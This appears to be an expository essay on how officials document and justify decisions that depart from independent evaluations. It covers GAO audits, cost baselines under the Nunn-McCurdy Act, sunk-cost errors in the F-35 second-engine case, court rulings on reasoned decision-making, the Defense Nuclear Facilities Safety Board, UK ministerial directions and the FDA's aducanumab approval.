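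GAO concluded that the department had not fully analysed and documented the effects of the cuts before it built some of them into its 2026 budget request. The department also had no plan to study the lessons afterwards. GAO recommended one, and the department agreed. GAO took no position on whether the cuts were a good idea, and reported both early benefits and early problems (Inside Government Contracts, *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts*, 2026).

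### GAO's own IT plan

In August 2026 GAO's inspector general found a similar fault at GAO itself. In 2021 GAO had paid a contractor about $1 million for a five-year plan to modernise its computer systems, which would cost an estimated $29 million to carry out. GAO summarised the plan for Congress. Less than 18 months after finalising the plan, GAO stopped using it and managed the projects individually, but nobody wrote down the decision or the reasons. GAO OIG's *Information Technology Modernization* (2026) cites GAO's own internal-control standards in criticising this omission. Senior executives who arrived later did not know how their predecessors had reached the decision.

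GAO officials suggested that the earlier leaders may not have thought there was a decision to document, because the work had evolved. CAPE's officials had given GAO a similar explanation for the Navy's network. The explanation can be honest, since a plan can change through many small steps, none of which seems to need a memo. But people outside the agency may continue to think the old plan is in effect. In July 2023, after two successive chief information officers had found the old plan no longer in active use, GAO was still saying in its public performance plan that the old plan would bring improvements.

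The consequences seem modest. By May 2026 GAO had completed 39 of the plan's 61 projects and was still working on 14. It could not easily say what the projects had cost, because it did not mark smaller ones as part of the plan in its accounts. GAO accepted the findings and both recommendations.

### Canada's F-35 purchase

In July 2010 the Canadian government announced that it would buy 65 F-35 fighters for C$9 billion without a competition. The Auditor General, Michael Ferguson, examined whether three departments had shown "due diligence" in the years before the announcement. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Replacing Canada's Fighter Jets* (2012) defines due diligence as requiring departments to analyse and document the benefits, risks, options and costs, make clear who is responsible for what, consult one another, obtain the necessary approvals and provide oversight. The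 office does not comment on the merits of government policy, and it did not assess whether the F-35 was a good aircraft.

In its audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada judged Canada's part in developing the F-35 favourably, including its early efforts to win work for Canadian companies, but was much more critical of the purchase. National Defence had taken key steps out of order and made important decisions without the required approvals or documents. The Office said the decision to buy was well under way four years before the announcement. The public works department, which handled government purchasing, became involved late and endorsed a purchase without competition before it had the required analyses. By then Canada was too involved with the F-35 to run a fair competition.

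Some of the paperwork therefore came too late to affect the choice. An auditor who checked only whether the documents were in the file would have missed this, so auditors build a timeline.

The briefing papers for ministers also omitted the risks of relying on an aircraft still in development, and National Defence did not give Parliament complete costs. The departments accepted the facts in the audit, but National Defence and the public works department rejected some of its conclusions. Ferguson told reporters that it was up to Parliament to decide what to do with the report, according to Wings Magazine. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts published its own report on the audit in November 2012.

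### Objections to the method

Auditors usually review a decision after the event, and warnings are easy to find in the file once a project has gone wrong. They can reduce the effect of hindsight by relying on what officials knew at the time. In November 2009 the Navy rated its own network programme red, its worst grade, on eight of 17 measures, including three problems it was supposed to fix before going further. It also noted that it had not defined the network's requirements and that this could hold up the test plan. It approved the next stage anyway, and in October 2010 the test plan was incomplete for that reason. GAO could therefore point to a warning that the Navy itself had recorded before the decision. Navy officials replied that they had thought the risks sufficiently under control.

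Hindsight can still affect which decisions auditors examine. Congressional committees asked for the B-2 review because they were worried about the antenna change, and nobody is likely to request an audit of a departure that went smoothly. The published cases therefore probably make departures look worse than they are on average.

GAO's criteria separate documentation from quality, which partly answers another objection, that auditors reward paperwork. GAO found the Navy's cost estimates substantially well documented, but also incomplete, insufficiently accurate and not credible. The objection has more force in the workforce review. As evidence that it had analysed the effect of cuts on readiness, the Missile Defense Agency supplied a memo on the goals of a staffing review, which included an instruction to managers to find a 20 percent reduction. The Pentagon's schools agency cited a law to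 support its analysis of stress on the military. A simple count of documents would have given both agencies credit, but GAO presented these as examples of what it had received and said it could not determine whether the analyses consistently covered each effect.

Some evidence links better analysis to better results. In 2009 Sullivan and a GAO team compared 32 weapons programmes that had started since fiscal year 2003. They counted a programme as having high growth if its costs had risen by at least 25 percent or it was more than a year late. One of the nine programmes that had considered a broad range of alternatives had high growth, compared with eight of the 13 that had considered a narrow range. But only three of the ten programmes with no analysis of alternatives had high growth.

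These numbers are small, and the programmes without an analysis may have been simpler. Still, the numbers give little reason to think a narrow analysis is better than none. Several officials told the team that analyses had often just validated an option the military had already picked, which would help explain the result. The comparison also concerns the range of options programmes considered, so it cannot show whether writing down the reasons for a departure improves the decision.

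Finally, auditors cannot compel anyone, so they depend on legislators to press an agency, as McCaskill and Collins did over the Navy's network, or to change the law. Congress changed the law on workforce cuts through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires clearer guidance on the seven effects and extends the analysis to reductions of 50 or more employees made outside the normal planning process.

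Agencies often carry out only some of an audit's recommendations, so it matters which ones they choose. By September 2015, according to GAO, the Navy had carried out two of GAO's four recommendations on the network, one for better scheduling and one for better information for future reviews. It had not carried out the two that challenged the decision itself, which called for a fresh look at the alternatives and a limit on spending. GAO closed those two because the Navy had gone ahead with its approach and the chance to benefit had passed. An implementation rate of 50 percent would therefore overstate the audit's effect, since the Navy managed its approach better but never showed that the approach was the right choice.

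## Choosing the comparison baseline

GAO wanted the Navy to compare its network plan with the alternatives it had passed over. Such a comparison needs a baseline, meaning the option, estimate or situation against which someone measures a decision's costs, benefits or risks. Two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about the decision because they chose different baselines.

Suppose the army approved its new radio on the understanding that it would cost $100 million over ten years, although independent estimators had put the cost at $145 million. A year later it revised the plan to $130 million, and the programme office now expects $150 million. Keeping the old radios for the same ten years would cost $170 million because they often break.

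| Baseline | Cost | The new radio, at $150 million, is | Useful for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo continued | $170 million | 12% cheaper | Whether to replace the old radios at all |
| Earlier independent estimate | $145 million | 3% dearer | Whether officials had good reason to approve a lower figure |
| Original approved plan | $100 million | 50% dearer | Whether the army is getting what it agreed to |
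| Latest revised plan | $130 million | 15% dearer | Whether managers have controlled costs since the revision |

The general can truthfully defend the purchase by saying that the radio saves $20 million, and a critic can just as truthfully attack the army's planning by saying that the radio costs 50% more than the army approved.

A status quo baseline is a forecast of what will happen if the decision-maker changes nothing. It differs from the present situation because old equipment wears out. The US Air Force's Minuteman III nuclear missile is 50 years old, and delays to its replacement, Sentinel, may keep it in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). Anyone comparing Sentinel with the status quo has to include the cost of keeping the old missile working for that long.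 GAO expects every analysis of alternatives to include the status quo, because without it a team can make arbitrary comparisons. But an option can easily beat a bad status quo without being the best one available. The Navy compared its revised network plan only with the status quo, which left open whether another approach would have been better.

The earlier evaluation's estimate is the figure the independent evaluators reported, based on their assumptions at the time. Officials cannot explain a departure without it. In the radio example, it is also the most awkward baseline for the officials who approved the plan, because it was within $5 million of the present figure.

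The original approved plan is what the decision-maker agreed to at the start. For major weapons programmes, the U.S. Code requires a baseline description of cost, schedule, performance and supportability. The original description is the one prepared before the programme enters full development, or when the programme begins if that is later. The latest revised plan is the most recent version that someone with authority has approved. If nobody has revised the plan, the two are the same.

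A number with no baseline can also mislead. Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports on a GAO review which found that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The headline misreports this duration as a delay.

### Making the figures comparable

Even with the right baseline, a percentage difference means little if the two figures measure different things. GAO tells cost estimators to normalise their data by adjusting for differences in accounting, inflation, quantity and learning (workers usually build the hundredth aircraft faster than the first). For most comparisons, the figures should match in scope, quantity, period, price year and discounting.

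A change of scope can look like an increase in cost. In 2018 the Army estimated the running costs of only the A2 version of its M88 armoured recovery vehicle. Its 2023 estimate was 94 percent higher, partly because it also covered the A1, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026). A wide scope can also hide cost growth. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by 22.9 and 24.0 percent since the 2008 budget, but the programme as a whole had not crossed the threshold at which the Pentagon must notify Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

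Buying fewer units lowers the total cost but raises the average cost per unit, including development. The Pentagon planned to buy 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs, then cut the order to 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, and the total bill fell too. But the fixed development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the average cost including development rose by 17 percent. Both supporters and critics of the programme could therefore have cited an accurate figure that suited their case.

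The period an estimate covers matters most for running costs. The Army recently raised its standard assumption for the useful life of several vehicles from 20 years to 30. If a truck costs the same to run each year, the change raises its lifetime running cost by 50 percent. An analyst comparing a new 30-year estimate with an old 20-year one can correct for this by using annual costs or recalculating the old estimate over 30 years.

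Both figures also have to use prices from the same year. With inflation at 3 percent a year, something that cost $100 million in 2016 would cost about $134 million in 2026 with no real change in cost. Estimators therefore convert both figures to constant dollars, which express costs in the prices of a single chosen year.

Discounting is a separate adjustment for timing. People generally value money now more than the same amount later, even without inflation, because they could use it in the meantime. An analyst divides a sum due in *n* years by (1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *r* is the annual discount rate. A saving of $10 million in 20 years is worth about $5.5 million today at a 3 percent rate and about $2.6 million at 7 percent. A project that costs money early and saves it late therefore looks worse at a higher rate, and two studies that use different rates can disagree even if they share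 every other assumption.

### Sunk costs and the F-35's second engine

When the Pentagon proposed cancelling the F-35's second engine in 2006, it relied on a break-even calculation from 2002. Developing the engine would cost $2.8 billion, and competition between the two manufacturers would then lower the price of each engine. The 2002 study found that the department would have to buy 2,500 engines at the lower prices to recover the $2.8 billion. Simple division gives the saving on each engine:

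$2.8 billion ÷ 2,500 engines = $1.12 million per engine

By 2006 the department had spent about a third of the $2.8 billion. That money was a sunk cost, meaning a cost that no available choice could recover. The department would have spent it whether it kept the second engine or cancelled it, so it could not count for or against either option. The calculation should have used only the money still to be spent:

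$2.8 billion × ⅔ ≈ $1.87 billion

$1.87 billion ÷ $1.12 million per engine ≈ 1,670 engines

GAO put the new break-even point at about 1,700 engines, using the 2002 study's data and its assumption that competition would save 20 percent. The department planned to buy about 2,400 of the single-engine aircraft for the American services, so the second engine could pay for itself with about 70 percent of that order if the department bought the engines under competition. Under the old figure, the second engine could not pay for itself unless the department also sold aircraft abroad or bought spare engines.

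The department judged the case for continuing on the full development cost, including money already spent, which made cancelling look better. This was inconsistent with its estimate that cancelling would free $2 billion, which counted only future spending. People usually make the opposite mistake with sunk costs and continue a poor project because they do not want to waste what they have spent.

The full $2.8 billion is still the right figure for judging whether starting the engine project was a good idea, but an official deciding whether to continue needs the smaller figure, the remaining cost. Likewise, if the army has already spent $40 million of the $150 million for its new radio, finishing it will cost $110 million, and that is the amount to compare with $170 million for keeping the old radios.

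GAO corrected a clear error by removing the sunk cost, but larger uncertainties remained about whether the engine was worth finishing. The result depends heavily on the assumed saving, which the department disputed. If competition saved 10 percent instead of 20, the break-even point would double to about 3,300 engines. The simple division also doesn't reflect that the department would pay for development years before most of the savings arrived. However, it also leaves out any savings on maintenance and spare parts, which would lower the break-even point.

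### Original and revised plans in the Nunn-McCurdy law

A revised baseline can hide cost growth even if every revision is reasonable. Suppose a programme must report to Congress when its cost rises 15 percent above its current plan. If its managers revise the plan each time the cost has risen by 14 percent, they never have to report. After four revisions, the programme costs 69 percent more than at the start.

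The US Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapon's cost rises too far. Growth is measured from both the current baseline and the original one. Congress added the original baseline in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006, to stop the department from avoiding a breach by revising the baseline. According to the Congressional Research Service, 11 programmes that had not been in breach under the old rules moved into the "significant" breach category as a result.

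| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

Exceeding either threshold in a table row is enough for a breach. The army approved its radio programme at $100 million, revised the figure to $130 million and now expects to spend $150 million, which is 15.4 percent over the revised plan and 50 percent over the original. If the law covered such a small programme and the number of radios had not changed, the increase over the revised plan would be a significant breach and the increase over the original plan a critical one.

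The thresholds apply to unit costs, which the department calculates in two ways. One divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the other divides only the procurement cost. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* requires the department to state any increase in constant dollars, so ordinary inflation does not trigger a breach.

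After a significant breach, the department must notify Congress and explain the cost increase. After a critical one, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and, in consultation with the director of CAPE, reassess the programme, including the cost of reasonable alternatives. The Secretary must then terminate the programme unless they certify that it is essential to national security, that CAPE's director considers the new cost estimate reasonable, that it has higher priority than the programmes that will lose funding to pay for it, and that its management can control further cost growth. A programme that survives normally loses its earlier approval and has to restructure. The Pentagon recorded 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. Most breaches do not end in cancellation.

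Using unit costs brings back the problem of quantity. The Small Diameter Bomb's 17 percent increase counted as a significant breach even though the bombs had become cheaper to buy. In 2011 Congress created a partial exception for critical breaches. A programme can keep its earlier approval if a change in quantity caused nearly all the growth and the department did not make that change because of rising costs, delays or technical trouble. The condition about motive is sensible because the department could otherwise cut a troubled programme's order and attribute the higher unit cost to the cut.

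### The double test applied to running costs

Until December 2025, a separate law applied a test similar to Nunn-McCurdy's to the cost of operating and supporting a weapon, which the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds do not cover. The military departments had to report critical growth if the estimated cost for the rest of a weapon's life was at least 25 percent above the most recent independent cost estimate, or at least 50 percent above the original baseline. The first of these comparisons used an earlier evaluation as its baseline, whereas Nunn-McCurdy uses the latest approved plan.

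In April 2026 GAO reported on the 36 reviews that the departments carried out under this law in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The departments found critical cost growth in 14 weapon systems, seven in the Army and seven in the Navy, and cost changes below the thresholds in another 16. They could not make a determination for the remaining six, which included the Minuteman III and the Navy's Ohio-class and Virginia-class submarines, because they lacked a usable earlier estimate, so the absence of a finding does not show that those systems avoided critical growth.

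The results varied greatly with the baseline and with the choice between total and unit cost:

| Weapon system | Baseline | Growth in total cost | Growth in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPD-17 amphibious ships | 2019 independent estimate | 43% | 43% |
| LPD-17 amphibious ships | 1996 original plan | 277% | 74% |
| Arleigh Burke destroyers | 2017 independent estimate | 67% | 26% |
| MH-60S helicopters | 2002 original plan | 295% | 96% |
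| Joint Light Tactical Vehicle | 2019 independent estimate | 161% | 82% |

The LPD-17's figures range from 43 to 277 percent. The Navy had bought 14 more ships than it planned in 1996, which accounts for much of the increase in total cost. The 74 percent increase in unit cost is harder to explain, although the Navy attributed some of it to upgrades and extra maintenance that the ships needed.

The departments also measured growth differently. The Army used total cost until fiscal year 2023, then switched to unit cost after CAPE recommended checking whether unit costs would allow more meaningful comparisons. The Navy began using both in 2024. The Air Force mostly used total cost but sometimes used unit cost, because its officials believed the law let them choose. It found no critical growth in either year. GAO did not suggest that the Air Force had picked the more favorable measure, but an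 office with a weak case could do so when the rule leaves the choice open.

Much of the reported growth reflected changes in what the departments counted. Of the 14 systems, 12 had longer lives than the earlier estimates assumed, 11 had larger quantities, and 11 included costs that the earlier estimates had left out. But 10 also had unplanned costs, such as more expensive fuel or larger crews. The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, for example, needed two or three operators per vehicle instead of one.

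Because the Army and Navy certified the growth in all 14 systems as necessary for national security, the law did not require them to submit plans to reduce it. Congress then removed the reporting requirement through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The departments will still make independent estimates of running costs every five years. GAO argues that they should keep tracking the growth, though they no longer have to report it to Congress.

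### When to revise a baseline

An old baseline can become useless when the program changes. The Navy's cost estimate for its Medium Tactical Vehicle Replacement, a truck, was 477 percent above the original 1995 plan. Since 1995, the Navy had added 9,750 vehicles to the order, extended their service life from 22 years to 42 and improved their armour. Because the 1995 plan described a much smaller fleet, it would not have given a manager a sensible target for controlling costs.

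Leaving a baseline unchanged can also mislead people, because a programme that keeps an impossible date in its plan will appear to be on schedule until the date arrives. In its 2026 annual review, GAO found that several major programmes had not set new delivery dates despite delays, which raised doubts about how realistic the dates were. Military Times reported that GAO expected the 12-year average to rise for this reason.

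Revising a baseline is legitimate if the work has changed or nobody can meet the old plan, and if readers can still find the old plan. Pentagon rules come close to this standard. The department can revise a current baseline at major reviews, when it restructures a programme and fully funds the new plan, after a breach, or when the programme has changed so much that the old baseline is impractical. Its policy forbids revising a baseline to avoid a Nunn-McCurdy breach. For missile defence programmes, the U.S. Code requires the director of the Missile Defense Agency to give Congress a justification, the specific changes and their effective date.

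The original baseline has stronger protection. The department may replace it only after critical cost growth, and must tell Congress why. Oddly, this means a programme whose cost has grown by 45 percent keeps its original baseline, while one whose cost has grown by 55 percent may get a new one. The threat of termination makes this an unattractive way to get a new baseline, but the change can still make a programme look healthier than its history warrants.

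Sentinel is likely to raise this problem. After the programme's critical breach in January 2024, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment rescinded its approval for full development and the associated baselines. As of February 2026, the Air Force was still working towards a new approval. The estimated cost was at least $141 billion, and the first flight had slipped by about four years to March 2028, according to Military Times. Once Sentinel has new baselines, its measured growth will restart from zero. That will help its managers, who need a plan they can meet, but anyone judging the whole programme will also need the old figures.

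Congress handled this problem well in 2006, when it introduced the test against the original baseline. It let programmes that had already exceeded their original estimates by more than 50 percent treat their current baseline as the original, but their reports to Congress had to keep showing the first estimate, unaltered, alongside the substitute and any later revision. Officials who revise a baseline can also ask whether they would have made the same change if it had made the programme look worse.

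### The form of a documented comparison

A documented comparison is a written, item-by-item account of how the new decision's evidence and assumptions differ from those of the earlier evaluation, and why. It can be a table with five columns. The Pentagon could have completed one for the second engine in 2006 from information it already had:

| Item | Earlier finding | Present finding | Reason for the difference | Evidence |
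|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost to recover | $2.8 billion (2002) | About $1.9 billion, in 2002 prices | A third of the money is spent | Spending records |
| Break-even point | 2,500 engines | About 1,700 engines | Lower cost to recover; same 20% saving assumed | Calculation from the 2002 data |
| Support costs | Better reliability could save $3 billion (1998) | Some costs would rise | Two engines need separate spares and tools | No full analysis yet |
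| Risk of a single engine | A second engine would improve fleet readiness | Risk acceptable | Main engine progressing well | 4,600 hours of ground tests; no flights |
| Overall recommendation | Continue | Cancel | Other programmes need the money | Services' budget proposals; about $2 billion freed |

The table would have made the weak points in the department's case easy to find and put its best argument, the need for money, on the record.

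The table should always include a row for the overall recommendation. A decision-maker who has to write "continue" next to the earlier evaluators' "cancel" cannot imply that they agreed. The table should also include important findings that have not changed. Otherwise officials could list only the findings that new evidence has changed in their favor and leave out those that still count against their decision.

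The column for reasons should distinguish a change in circumstances from a change in method. "Fuel costs more" and "we now count fuel" can each explain the same increase in the estimate, but only the first means that the weapon has become more expensive to run. If both apply, the analyst should recalculate the earlier figure using the new method and show how much of the difference remains.

The evidence column needs enough detail for someone else to check it. GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* sets the standard that a cost analyst unfamiliar with the programme should be able to understand and replicate an estimate. If an item has no evidence, the officials should record that, as in the support-cost row. They may still decide to go ahead, but the decision-maker will know which part of the case rests on judgement.

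## What a written justification must contain, and whether it changes decisions

The US law on independent cost estimates does not require a written comparison like this. Some other laws require more, and a few make decision-makers explain a departure publicly or personally sign for it.

| Duty | Example | What the decision-maker must do | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider | Independent cost estimates for major US weapons | Consider the estimate before approving the programme | Congress, when it sets the budget |
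| Give reasons | Rules made by US federal agencies | Explain how the evidence supports the decision and admit any change of position | A court, which can set the decision aside |
| Reply in public | The US Energy Secretary's answers to a nuclear safety board | Accept or reject each recommendation in writing and publish the response | The board, then Congress |
| Take personal responsibility | UK ministerial directions | Sign an order to spend money against the top official's advice | Parliament, which can question the minister |

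The duties lower in the table ask more of the decision-maker, but judges regularly enforce only the duty to give reasons.

### The duty to consider

Under the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, a Pentagon official who has considered the independent estimate can approve a different figure without explaining why. The director of CAPE, the Pentagon's cost office, may join discussions of any discrepancy between the independent estimate and a military department's own. The director may also comment on flaws in the department's estimate, but the statute doesn't require anyone to respond.

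An auditor can check that the official received the estimate before deciding, which guards against omission. But the file will not show how long the official considered it.

In 2009 Congress also required officials to disclose how likely the real cost was to stay within an estimate. For an estimate at the 80 percent confidence level, the estimators believe there is an 80 percent chance that the real cost will not exceed it. Suppose they give the army's new radio a 50 percent chance of costing no more than $145 million and an 80 percent chance of costing no more than $165 million. An official who used the $145 million estimate would have had to disclose the 50 percent level, explain the choice and justify going below 80 percent.

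Congress dropped the special justification for levels below 80 percent in January 2011, according to the notes in an older edition of the U.S. Code. Officials still had to disclose the level and their reasons for choosing it. A 2016 act replaced that duty, and cost estimates now need only a discussion of risk, its possible effect on costs and ways to reduce it.

The change has some merit. Estimators of a new kind of weapon have few past programmes to work from, so an exact percentage can suggest more knowledge than they have. Funding every programme at the 80 percent level would also tie up money that most would not need. But a percentage made it easy to see when a programme was funded at 50 percent rather than 80, whereas an official can fill a discussion of risk with remarks that apply to any programme.

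### The duty to give reasons

Federal agencies that make rules face a stricter test, because a court can set aside a rule they have not adequately explained. In the leading case, the US government had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, both of which protect people without their having to buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) dropped the requirement in 1981. Carmakers were planning to fit automatic belts that people could easily detach, and the agency said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points.

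In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. An agency has to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Doubts about detachable belts were a reason to stop accepting them, but NHTSA still thought that airbags worked and had not written a single sentence about requiring airbags alone. Lawyers defending the decision offered other reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court refused to consider them because the agency had not given them itself.

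The Court's discussion of the belts is more useful to a decision-maker who faces uncertain evidence. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as other drivers used ordinary ones. NHTSA doubted that this result would apply to everyone, partly because buyers of those cars were not typical. The Court left that question to the agency's experts, but held that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". The agency must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. NHTSA had overlooked, for example, that an automatic belt keeps working by itself once someone has reattached it, so people who wear belts only occasionally might wear them much more.

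The ruling sent the question back to the agency, and in 1984 the Department of Transportation issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection. Congress later made airbags compulsory. Public attitudes to car safety were also changing, so the ruling was probably only part of the reason for these changes.

Until 2004, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) generally did not act against broadcasters over a single, passing swear word. That year it announced that one could be enough, and admitted that this conflicted with its earlier decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the change in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009). Under the ruling, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and has good reasons, but it does not have to convince a court that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain the change more fully if the new policy rests on factual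 findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

The case was about an agency's own past policy, but the distinction also applies to independent evaluations. If the general accepts that the radio fails after about forty hours but buys it anyway because the troops need something now, a paragraph may be enough to explain the decision. A general who denies that the radio fails that often is contradicting a finding, and has to show what the testers got wrong or what has changed since, ideally in a documented comparison.

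Some judges have wanted to leave agencies more freedom. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part in *State Farm*, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise its programmes. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, defends the duty because it stops policy from swinging between extremes with each new president.

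But Pierce also finds the duty hard to reconcile with the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that courts apply in these cases. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld an agency's action solely because the agency's lawyer argued that the agency might have had a plausible reason. Pierce thinks justices who stick closely to a statute's wording could return to something like that standard, although a unanimous 2025 ruling by the Court relied on the duty to explain a change of position. The duty may not bind the president at all, because the Act does not cover presidents, and by one count 137 statutes let them act directly.

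### The duty to reply in public

Courts become involved only if someone sues. In 1988, Congress added another source of pressure on decision-makers by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the Energy Secretary on the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. The Board now oversees about 100 facilities but cannot regulate or fine anyone. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the law that created the Board includes provisions designed to make its advice hard to ignore.

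The main provision is a compulsory exchange of letters, which the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* sets out in steps:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation with its supporting analysis, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board publishes the final recommendation and asks for public comments.
3. The Secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 with the Board's permission, to accept or reject the recommendation in whole or in part, and must publish the response.
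4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish it with the reasons and report both to Congress.

A Secretary who wants to reject the Board's advice has to answer twice, the second time after hearing the Board's response to the first answer. If the Secretary accepts the advice, the department has to write a plan, normally carry it out within a year, and explain to Congress if it takes longer. The law exempts classified information from publication.

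In June 2019 the Board recommended stronger safety measures at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the department handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board was worried that accidents there could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people. The department rejected the whole recommendation in September, arguing that its safety programmes gave adequate protection and that extra work would duplicate improvements already under way. In December the Board replied that these improvements would not fully address the danger to workers in the near or long term. The department stood by its rejection in January 2020.

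The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020) summarises the department's reasons, which were a new safety analysis, better emergency management and a planned building that could withstand earthquakes. These reasons are substantive but only partly answer the Board. The department treated work that was "complete or underway" as having met the Board's concerns, but a planned building cannot protect people who still work in the old one. Readers can find this gap because both sides had to publish their positions. However, the exchange did not change the decision, and the notice appeared exactly a year after the recommendation.

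This was at most the first time the Department of Energy had completely rejected one of the Board's recommendations, although the campaign group SRS Watch, in *An Ominous Sign for Safety at DOE Sites?* (2019), called it the first rejection ever. The department's *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011) followed a reaffirmation by the Board, which the law requires only after the Secretary has rejected at least part of a recommendation. If complete rejections were that rare, the duty to reply may have discouraged them, or the Board may have avoided recommending anything it expected the Secretary to refuse.

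The department gave much weaker reasons in another case. In February 2020 the Board recommended changes to the department's nuclear safety regulations, which the department was already rewriting. The department rejected some changes because it was considering the matter in the rewrite, and others because they were outside the rewrite's scope. Together, these two reasons could justify rejecting any proposal about the regulations, whatever its merits. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2020) complained that the department had given no substantive technical basis for the rejections.

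A new Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, accepted a revised version of the recommendation in September 2021, more than three months after the Board revised it, although the law allows 30 days. In the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), Granholm maintained that the existing rules were adequate and declined to promise any particular change to them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2022) judged that the department had not fully embraced some of its proposals but that the department's approach could still lead to improvements. By October 2024 the department had completed 11 of the plan's 17 milestones, and it later reported delays to three items, according to the Department of Energy (2026). An official can therefore accept advice and still follow only part of it, which is harder to catch than a rejection because the law requires the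 second round of replies only when the Secretary rejects something.

The procedure also depends on a working Board. The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. By November it had one member left, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* (2025). Officials told GAO that the Board would be unable to issue recommendations if it went without a quorum for a prolonged period. The Secretary would then have no recommendations to answer.

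The Board also needs information, but Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that its chair had complained to Congress about being denied unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities. The law lets the Secretary withhold information only from people who lack a security clearance or do not need it for their work.

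### The duty to take personal responsibility

In the UK, the most senior civil servant in each department is normally its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the accounting officer asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The accounting officer then carries out the order, and the minister takes responsibility for it. The National Audit Office receives the papers, and the department normally publishes them.

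Kids Company was a London charity for vulnerable children that had received tens of millions of pounds from successive governments. In June 2015 it sought £3 million from the Cabinet Office to pay for a restructuring. Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, advised ministers that he could not be confident the grant was good value, because the charity had failed to meet the conditions of an earlier one. Two ministers, Matthew Hancock and Oliver Letwin, directed him to pay it. The charity received the money on 30 July and closed on 5 August.

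Heaton worked for the Cabinet Office, so his advice was not an independent evaluation in the sense used here. But the ministers handled it very openly, and everyone knew afterwards who had objected, why, and who had made the decision.

The charity's collapse is weaker evidence against the ministers' decision than it seems. News of a police investigation into abuse allegations broke as the grant was paid, and donors withdrew. The police found no evidence of crime. In 2021 a High Court judge called the allegations unfounded and concluded that the restructuring would probably have succeeded without them.

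A direction may have most of its effect before anyone signs it. A minister who knows that officials will ask for one may improve the plan or drop it. Such cases leave little public record, so counting published directions can't show how common they are.

### Aducanumab and the change of grounds

The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, on 7 June 2021 and gave its reasons the same day. It later published internal review documents. The FDA acknowledged that its outside advisers had disagreed, but its reasons supported a different kind of approval from the one they had considered.

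Biogen stopped two large trials of the same design in March 2019, after an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Biogen's later analysis of a larger set of data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the successful trial, viewed on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether that trial could reasonably serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given everything else they knew. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

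These questions concerned ordinary approval, which requires a company to show that patients benefit. The FDA instead granted accelerated approval based on a marker, amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The drug had reduced amyloid in both trials. The advisers had not voted on whether this reduction was likely to help patients. At their meeting, an FDA official had told them that the agency was not using amyloid as a stand-in for effectiveness. According to a December 2022 report by the staff of two House committees, the FDA considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review.

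Strictly, the FDA did not contradict its advisers' votes, since someone could agree with every vote and still think that amyloid justified accelerated approval. But the FDA had written the questions and could have called the advisers back to ask about amyloid. It had also changed its own position since November. Under the principle in the Fox case, the FDA needed to address that change directly in its written reasons, because a sceptical reader would want that explained most. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

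In 2022 a large trial found that lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline. This gives some support to the FDA's assumption that reducing amyloid was likely to help patients. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024, citing its priorities, before finishing the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit.

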